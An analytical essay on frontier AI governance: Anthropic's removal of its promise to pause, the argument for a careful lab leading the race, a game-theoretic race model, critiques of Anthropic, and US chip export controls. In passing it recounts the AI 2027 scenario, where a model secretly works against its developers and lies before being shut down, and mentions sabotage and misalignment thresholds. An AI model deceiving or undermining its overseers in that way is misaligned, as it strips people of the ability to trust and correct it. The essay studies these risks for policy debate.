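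There is less evidence that tests have changed what governments do. Britain funds AISI and publishes its findings for decision makers, but the government says the institute's first report on AI trends was not meant to make policy recommendations. A company or regulator could give test results more influence by stating, before testing begins, which results would block a release and who has the authority to block it. Auditors would then have a rule to enforce, and outsiders could check whether they had enforced it.

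## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a rule of this kind. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. On 24 February 2026 it withdrew the promise, arguing that a company that stopped alone could leave the world less safe. If that is right, keeping the promise would have been a substitution error. Critics answer that a promise is of little use if the company that made it can drop it once keeping it requires a sacrifice.

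### How the promise worked

The policy consisted of conditional commitments of the form "if a model reaches capability X, we will not proceed without safeguard Y". Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. For instance, if a model could help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons, the company had to apply ASL-3, which included filters to block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to define them later.

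In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable.

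Anthropic's promise to pause always had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the clause widened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

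Anthropic explained in February 2026 that it had hoped the promise would help before anyone had to pause, by forcing its own staff to build safeguards in time and encouraging rivals and lawmakers to copy the policy. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments to act, and that they would then help with safeguards no company could build alone.

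The early steps mostly worked. Anthropic developed better filters to comply with ASL-3 and switched them on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union now require such frameworks by law. The later steps failed. Anthropic found it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments moved slowly.

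### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

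Anthropic also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals that the company grades itself on, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each Risk Report, the company estimates the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If that explanation relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it.

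Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. The duty applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that can compress two years of AI progress into one. The table compares the two policies when such a model is on the way and the safeguards are not ready.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
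| One is about to reach the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards and proceed | May proceed |
| Nothing certain | Pauses | May proceed |
| None is close | Pauses | Delays until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| All those near this level have strong safeguards | Pauses | Delays until it matches them |

The second row matters most, because Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Uncertainty about rivals was a reason to stay strict under the old policy, but the new one requires Anthropic to delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful.

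Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. The April revisions stated that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit and gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel biological weapons. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, the company said it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no rule required it. That version also let it limit access to unredacted Risk Reports to as few as 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read them.

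### The argument for dropping the promise

Anthropic's reasoning can be set out as an argument about means and ends:

1. The purpose of the pause was to lower the risk of catastrophe for the world as a whole.
2. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.
3. Rivals and governments are unlikely to join in soon.
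4. Anthropic could not build the safeguards required for much more capable models without either their help or a long pause.
5. Keeping the promise would therefore probably lead to a lone pause that made the world less safe.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite at Anthropic, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. People who relied on the promise dispute this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on the post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. According to Mowshowitz, many people who feared AI saw the promise as a compromise. They could accept Anthropic continuing to build AI because it would stop if it could not meet its conditions. They wanted to limit the danger that Anthropic itself could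 impose on others. A calculation that the world is safer without this limit does not resolve their objection, because a company can have a duty not to endanger people even if somebody else would endanger them more.

The claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe depends on how others respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80% if Anthropic carries on. If it pauses and nobody reacts, the chance falls to 79%, because a careful developer has fallen behind. If the pause alarms governments into acting, the chance rises to 88%. The pause is worthwhile if it has more than a one in nine chance of getting governments to act.

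Karnofsky thinks a pause in the political climate of early 2026 would have made Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and helped its rivals raise money and hire. His main reason is that there is a long period when a company can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot show that it is dangerous either. Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it could not rule out that its models would help people make weapons. More than nine months later, after an expensive randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a rule requires a company to pause as soon as it cannot show that a model is safe, the pause will tend to come when outsiders are hardest to convince.

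This is a good objection to fixing the trigger at that point, but it does not show that every pause by a single company would backfire. Karnofsky accepts that such a pause could be right in the future. Anthropic also conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared, where a careful company stops and reckless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". A company that stops training larger models can still do safety research on the ones it has, although its findings may become less relevant as rivals advance.

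Anthropic had better evidence that others would not join. No government had come close to requiring a pause, and Karnofsky believes that some companies just behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But political will depends partly on what Anthropic does. One commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that the company should be telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable, instead of treating the lack of support as bad luck. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it.

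On the safeguards, Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". The company had never properly defined ASL-4 and ASL-5, and it considered defining them in a way that was easy to satisfy, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Such definitions would have kept the promise on paper while defeating its purpose, and outsiders would have found this harder to notice than an open withdrawal.

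### Pressure on the people doing the measuring

Karnofsky has another argument, which would hold even if a pause by Anthropic alone did no harm. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He also worries that the security requirements drew effort towards a few conspicuous defences against theft of the weights, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, and away from many duller improvements.

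Karnofsky wanted the policy changed, so his testimony is not neutral. But Anthropic had admitted to a smaller case of the same kind in October 2024. The original policy required a full round of tests every three months. The company found that its teams were prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months. The tests were meant to find out what the models could do, and the fixed timetable had begun to interfere with that.

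Any rule with consequences gives people a reason to misreport. Restaurant owners have a reason to overlook mice in the kitchen, so cities send inspectors rather than abolish hygiene rules. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. It replies that no established organisations do this work, and that it is experimenting with outside reviewers. For now, it has to use one only if the Trust asks for a review, or if the published version of a Risk Report on a highly capable model omits important information. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" until such organisations exist, and suggest that it could help create them by committing to work with them.

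Under the new policy, Anthropic still has a reason to find its risks small, because it has to justify them by their benefits. But admitting that the risks are large no longer forces it to stop.

### Why a promise has to bind

Semafor reported that an Anthropic board member used the image of Odysseus tied to the mast to describe what the company was giving up. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him there so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He knows that he will want to change course and that his reasons will seem good to him at the time, so the ropes would be useless if he could untie himself whenever he judged it best.

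Reconsidering a promise each time it comes due can destroy its value, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a promise to pause raises the probability of avoiding catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points as long as people believe it, because staff prepare and rivals follow. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the promise comes due, and that pausing would then lower the probability by 1 point. Making the promise and keeping it raises the probability by an average of 0.5 − (0.2 × 1) = 0.3 points. But when the promise comes due, the company already has the benefit, and pausing would only lower the probability by 1 point. A company that decides case by case will therefore break its promise. If everyone can foresee this, nobody believes the promise and the company doesn't get the 0.5-point benefit.

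If pausing would subtract 5 points, the same sum values the promise at 0.5 − (0.2 × 5) = −0.5 points, and the company should not have made it. Karnofsky takes a similar position. He thinks it is harder than he once believed to choose commitments that will still look sensible years later, and that a badly chosen one leads people to comply with its wording while resenting its purpose. He also doubts that the threat of a pause did much to motivate staff. In his experience, they acted because the company had publicly declared a goal and missing it would be embarrassing. Mowshowitz replies that aspirations do little to restrain a company once it no longer wants to meet them.

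Most of the critics do not think Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said that abandoning it was right, but that people who break promises should face consequences. Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting the change in advance, which he considers far better than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. Their complaint is that Anthropic benefited from a stronger promise than it was prepared to keep. A critic had said online that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger now says that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Another employee, Drake Thomas, says that the company and many of its staff, himself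 included, presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement.

Pachocki's proposed cap on loss would depend on companies believing one another's promises to stop, and Anthropic is now a prominent example of a company that withdrew one. Mowshowitz fears that the withdrawal will embolden those who want to press ahead regardless. Karnofsky answers that no frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy, so admitting this does little harm. If he is right, the old promise gave outsiders false reassurance, and they are better off without it.

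Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion. They consider whether Anthropic should have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and added other measures. The first would have meant falling behind, and the second would have given the company a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. They prefer the third, although they first reacted negatively and still think it makes the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely. They would also have liked some unconditional promises that would be easy to keep, such as a minimum number of staff working on the roadmap or a board vote before any release above a certain capability level.

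Their list leaves out the option of giving someone else the power to hold Anthropic to its promise. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Trust, so the company could always release itself. Karnofsky objects that the revision took him about a year of effort, but a slow process doesn't give anyone else the power to block a change. A promise to pause that only a regulator or an independent trust could waive would have been more credible, but also more dangerous if badly designed. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry move toward this kind of outside control, since they would have third parties decide which developers' safety arguments are good enough.

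### When staying in the race becomes the end

Anthropic presents its place near the frontier as a means of doing safety research and influencing others, but people can come to pursue that position for its own sake too. Mowshowitz expects the conduct of worse rivals to become "a basically universal excuse to go forward". There will nearly always be a less careful developer somewhere, so the argument needs a condition under which Anthropic would conclude that taking part was no longer making the world safer, but the new policy does not state one.

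The company's record gives critics some grounds for suspicion. Ruben Bloom, another LessWrong regular, recalls employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. After it did, they cited the Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason to trust it instead. Anthropic has since removed that policy's promise to pause, and has kept advancing its AI. A company that honestly changed its mind as circumstances changed could have the same record, but one would expect some of those changes to hurt its business.

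The timing of the rewrite fits either reading. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, and Anthropic published a report on the new model's potential for sabotage anyway.

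Anthropic has also changed the higher threshold. Since July, it has not counted the threshold as crossed if AI tools dramatically speed up progress but other causes slow it enough to keep the overall pace constant. The company says the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a sensible aim. But if it made more changes like this whenever models neared the threshold, that would suggest it was adjusting the threshold to fit the models.

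Success on the roadmap is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met its goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It did so in October 2026, almost three months early. This work is useful and supports Karnofsky's view that specific, achievable goals motivate people. But Anthropic chose the goal partly because it seemed achievable, and the company judged the result itself. A company devoted to staying competitive could also meet goals that did not slow it down.

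A sacrifice would be more informative, and Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview in April, which no rule required, counts somewhat in its favour. So does the six-week delay to its next model, which it announced in November 2026 and which Amodei said he could extend (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). But the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so the delay was hardly the costly pause Mowshowitz had in mind.

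Anthropic's support for rules that would bind it along with everyone else is also evidence that it still cares about the original end. Since Williams and Freund criticised its efforts, Amodei has proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models. In November he published principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". One would expect this support from a company that dropped its promise because it could not solve the problem alone. But a company that mainly wanted to stay ahead might also support such rules if they burdened its rivals more, so the details of what Anthropic lobbies for matter.

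Karnofsky has a private document describing the circumstances in which he thinks pausing alone would be right, and says he may turn it into a public one. He does not want Anthropic to commit to pausing in those circumstances, because he is not confident that he can specify them well. Anthropic could publish them without making a commitment. Outsiders could then see whether the circumstances had arisen and, if so, ask why Anthropic had not paused.

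## A company leading the race in order to buy time for safety

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause partly because stopping alone would have cost it its place near the frontier. Some people in AI safety go further and want a careful company to lead. Their argument has four steps:

1. A developer that takes safety seriously gets ahead of developers that take it less seriously.
2. Because its rivals are some way behind, it can slow down without losing first place.
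3. It spends the time on making its models safe and protecting them from theft.
4. The first extremely powerful AI is therefore less likely to cause a catastrophe than if a careless developer had built it.

A lead is a means to a safer transition to advanced AI, and it serves that purpose only if the company eventually slows down and uses the time for safety work. This is easy to put off, because being first attracts customers and staff, and the company may lose them if it slows down.

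### Versions of the argument

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains an early version of this strategy. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

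This is a rare exit condition because it commits a company to handing the lead to a rival. It fits OpenAI's stated end, since the Charter counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build safe AGI. But OpenAI would decide which rivals are safety-conscious. The trigger also works badly when companies are only months apart, because they would all reach a better-than-even chance of success at about the same time and each could claim to be ahead.

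OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as one of the ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, does not repeat it, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could cover more situations than the old clause, but it does not commit OpenAI to anything specific. He also promises to be open about when and why the principles change, but he does not say whether the clause still applies.

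Anthropic's version, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", depends less on time. He says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In his November essay, he says that a careful company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and that its good practices attract staff whom its rivals also want. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this.

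A lead could be useful for safety even if Anthropic never used the extra time, provided that rivals copy what it does. There is some evidence that they do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But rivals may also copy a leader that loosens its rules.

Amodei applied the argument to countries in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead, or "security buffer", and that they could use part of it to learn how to understand what happens inside a model.

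In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a company uses its lead to make its AI safer. The fictional American company OpenBrain is months ahead of its Chinese competitor when its researchers find signs that its best model is working against them. A committee votes to slow down, outside researchers help to establish that the model has been lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down and builds more transparent models. It has time to do this partly because the American government gives it the computing power of its domestic rivals. In the scenario's other ending, OpenBrain carries on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. The AI Futures Project offered the slowdown ending as a forecast, not a recommendation. The good outcome requires the lead to be long enough to solve a research problem that nobody has yet solved, and it leaves a small committee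 with enormous power.

### What it costs to get ahead

Amodei admits that his strategy involves "a real tension". A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but that its record still vindicates the strategy.

Whether the acceleration is worthwhile depends on what the company does later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its efforts to get ahead bring forward the arrival of dangerous AI by four months, and that it then stops for three months to work on safety. The world has one month less to prepare than if the company had never competed. The company may still have done good, because researchers can learn more from a month with a nearly dangerous model than from a month with a weaker one. If a late month is worth two early ones, the three months gained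 outweigh the four lost. But the company may decide not to stop, and by then it will already have accelerated the arrival of dangerous AI.

Amodei adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. This is hard to reconcile with a comment that Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, attributes to Anthropic, "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the comment among nine criticisms that Calvin made in October. If safety work is only somewhat less effective from second place, Anthropic can weigh that loss against the harm of speeding everyone up. But if safety work is impossible from second place, everything else depends on staying first, and the company has no reason to ask how much harm that does.

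Calvin also lists deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the fact that Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei replied to Calvin that such investments were ordinary business and came before his September call for a slowdown. That is a reasonable defence against a charge of hypocrisy, but a leading company's ordinary business also accelerates the field.

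### What Anthropic has spent

A company that wants to lead in order to buy time for safety can show this by giving up some of its lead. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports a reply to Calvin in which Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. One was restricting Claude Mythos to Anthropic's cyber defence partners. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but waited for stronger safeguards against hacking before the general release in June. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

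The four months gave the partners a useful head start in finding and fixing software flaws before other people had comparable tools. By October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting such flaws. Anthropic gave up sales and some reputation for being first, but holding back a product does not in itself slow a company's research or reduce its lead in capability.

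The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November looks closer to the kind of sacrifice the argument requires. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his comment that this is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic were three months (about 13 weeks) ahead, a complete stop of six weeks would use up nearly half its lead.

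Anthropic did not stop all research, however. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities was a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is so short because Anthropic's staff can keep improving existing models and inventing better methods, and the training run that begins in January can use what they find. If the estimate is right, Anthropic probably also lost much less of its lead than Amodei's comparison suggests.

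Amodei said that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He did not say that the purpose was to postpone dangerous capabilities, so postponing them by only two or three days would not mean the delay had failed. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to other projects, including alignment. A hundred people working for six weeks do about eleven and a half person-years of work. If that work makes the next model much harder to steal, or less likely to deceive its users, the delay will have served its stated purpose even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they would have without it.

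Someone who uses the two or three days to judge the whole decision is therefore judging it against the wrong goal. Lifland avoids this by saying he is looking at it "from a capabilities delay perspective". His main goal is for nobody to build existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to do it safely, and days of delay are a sensible measure of progress towards that. He also expects more from making companies wait before they use new models in AI research, which Anthropic is trying for 14 days at a time.

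Judging whether the delay serves Anthropic's purpose is harder, because Amodei did not say how anyone would recognise the "higher standard" of security and alignment he wants. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei would postpone training further if necessary, which suggests that some internal test exists. A commenter on the LessWrong post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining and was moving on to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another replied that a fake delay would be egregious after such a public statement, and that somebody inside would expose it. The risk of exposure gives some protection against an outright lie, but less against a real delay that improves security only a little. Outsiders could detect such a delay only if Anthropic published what it had meant to achieve by January.

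### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of how much safety a lead allows. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, and care slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus care finishes first. The more care the winner has taken, the more likely its AI is to be safe, and an unsafe AI is a disaster for everyone. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds if another team wins safely. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind losing to a safe rival, to 1, where it considers that as bad as a disaster.

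Take two teams that know each other's progress, and suppose that full precautions would take 12 months. A team that does a quarter of the work has a 25% chance of avoiding disaster, a team that does half has a 50% chance, and so on. The more skilled team is three months ahead. How long it can spend on safety without provoking the other team to overtake it follows from the rules:

months available for safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to 12)

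| Enmity | Months the leader can spend | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 12 | 100% |

With an enmity of 1, the follower will skip every precaution to win, so the leader can spend only its three-month lead on safety. In the second row, the leader spends twice its lead and still wins. To overtake it, the follower would have to spend less than three months on safety, which would give it at most a 25% chance of winning without a disaster. If the follower lets the leader finish, there is a 50% chance of a safe outcome, which is worth half as much to the follower as its own victory. Either choice is worth at most 0.25 to the follower, so it gains nothing by cutting corners.

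Halving the enmity gives a company as much time for safety as doubling its lead. If a company went from three months ahead to six, but alarmed its rival enough to raise enmity from 0.5 to 1, it would have the same amount of time for safety as before. In this model, a company that wants time should care about how threatening its victory looks to others as well as how far ahead it is.

Armstrong and colleagues found that additional teams can increase the danger too. One reason is that the leader tends to have a smaller lead when there are more teams. If the teams' skills are spread at random over a range equal to 12 months of progress, the leader is ahead by an average of four months with two teams and two months with five. Founding another careful company therefore has a drawback, even if that company turns out to be the most careful of all. The researchers were surprised to find that the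 danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

The model leaves out a lot. It counts only the winner's precautions, so a company in the model cannot make the world safer by publishing a technique that its rivals adopt, which is most of what Amodei means by a Race to the Top. The model also doesn't allow the teams to negotiate.

Its results also depend heavily on how long full precautions would take. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but doesn't say how many months that would take. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development, and that nobody is a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. If full precautions took five years, a three-month lead at an enmity of 1 would give a 5% chance of avoiding disaster. On those assumptions, no lead that an American company could realistically get would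 be long enough, and a lead would mainly be useful for persuading others to slow down as well.

### When rushing loses

In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for *Time*, the researcher Katja Grace rejects the idea that AI development is a race that someone careful should win. She points out that in a traditional arms race, one side could at least come out ahead. With AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case all the companies that hurried would lose.

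Grace compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that although sprinting might break the ice, he would sprint more carefully than Bob, and Bob might be about to go. Grace thinks the right choice depends on several facts that the word "race" hides, including how much safer it is to go slower, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how others respond when one person speeds up.

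RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the post about Anthropic's delay, defends the sprinter with rough figures. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when the careful company moves quickly, and a 60% chance when somebody else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. His sum takes for granted that somebody else will move quickly. Suppose that if nobody did, the chance would be 95%, and write p for the probability that a rival races when the careful company holds back:

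chance of a good outcome if the company holds back = 95% − (35% × p)

At his 80%, racing is better only if p is above 43%. If the company's sprint also makes its rivals speed up, so that it wins only half the time, the figure for racing falls to 70%, and racing makes sense only if p is above 71%. The extra figures are invented, but they show where Grace and the sprinter disagree. Both could accept that the careful company is safer than Bob and still disagree about whether Bob would run.

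In 2026, with several companies already racing, a high value of p looks more plausible than it may have in 2023. But p can change. Grace argues that people can talk, make commitments and check whether others keep them, and that researchers and investors who stand to gain from winning have an interest in describing AI as an arms race. A company that tells everyone a race is inevitable may help cause one. Amodei has done something to lower p by calling for rules that would slow every frontier company, including his own, though he also says stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable".

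He does say that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This condition is narrower than OpenAI's old clause. It would not require Anthropic to stop if AI could be built safely through slow development, but the company's presence at the front of the race made slow development less likely.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on the company's strategy. The statement objects that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott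 and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories six days later.

A person can consistently fear a technology and want to build it first, since the argument for leading recommends exactly that. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, makes a more serious accusation when he describes "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). He is accusing the company of substituting the means for the end. The signatures show how widely people distrust the company, but they are weak evidence for this charge because the signatories have such different views. They include the leaders of PauseAI as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and is unlikely to object that Anthropic is moving too quickly.

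CAIS supports the accusation with three complaints, including that Anthropic removed its promise to pause and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Amodei had already addressed part of the lobbying complaint in October, when he told Calvin that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed. Calvin's evidence also included a more recent draft bill, leaked that month, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better. By the end of November he was writing that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. A company that only wanted protection from regulators would not have moved that way, but it is too early to know what Anthropic will lobby for.

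The remaining complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Anthropic warns the public about AI improving itself but presents the same ability to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion from its share sale, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, from people who have reason to want it to keep its lead. Amodei can reply that leading has always required money and that the company has repeatedly given up revenue for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that these sacrifices were costly and does not regard them as a scheme, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. He also thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

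Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, signed the statement and made a different argument the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is unsure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on an even greater responsibility to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary. A leading company is in an unusually good position to do this, because governments and rivals are more likely to believe an offer to slow down when it comes from the company with the most to lose.

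## Export controls and the American lead over China

Countries can try to lead in AI for the same reason that companies do. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI. Amodei lists these export controls among the measures that safety advocates, including Anthropic, supported to "preserve optionality" while the risks of AI were still unclear. Officials have given other reasons for the controls, and advocates differ on why they want the lead.

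### The official purposes

The first official purpose of the controls was military. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced the October 2022 rules, it said it wanted to make it harder for China to buy or produce certain advanced chips "used in military applications", as quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader aim, listing "protecting our technology advantages" as part of the administration's technology strategy (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). The two aims overlap but differ, because a chip that is never used in a weapon can still help China catch up.

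Under President Trump, officials have kept the aim of leading and added a commercial one. In January 2026, BIS cited the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority" in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In November, BIS tightened other rules but declared that the US was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes", in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

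Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, put it more bluntly in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*: "This is about winning the AI Arms Race."

The government seems willing to bargain over the controls, though none of these statements mentions bargaining. In September 2026, the US and China extended their trade truce by two months and left technology restrictions, tariffs and rare-earth supplies to the next round of talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The Treasury, whose secretary announced the extension, then helped write the November rule.

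### The rules in December 2026

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the newest restrictions, which took effect on 19 November. The January rule still governs direct sales to China.

| What a company wants to do | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ship an H200, or a similar or weaker chip, from the US to China | BIS decides case by case if the seller meets its conditions |
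| Ship a more powerful AI chip to China | BIS normally refuses |
| Ship advanced AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country | BIS normally refuses |
| Supply chips to a foreign data centre that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Needs a licence since November |
| Ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Needs a licence since November, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned buyers |

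The rule applies to data centres with a total processing performance above 12 million on the government's scale of chip speed. About 570 of the fastest chips that qualify for case-by-case review would reach this limit. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

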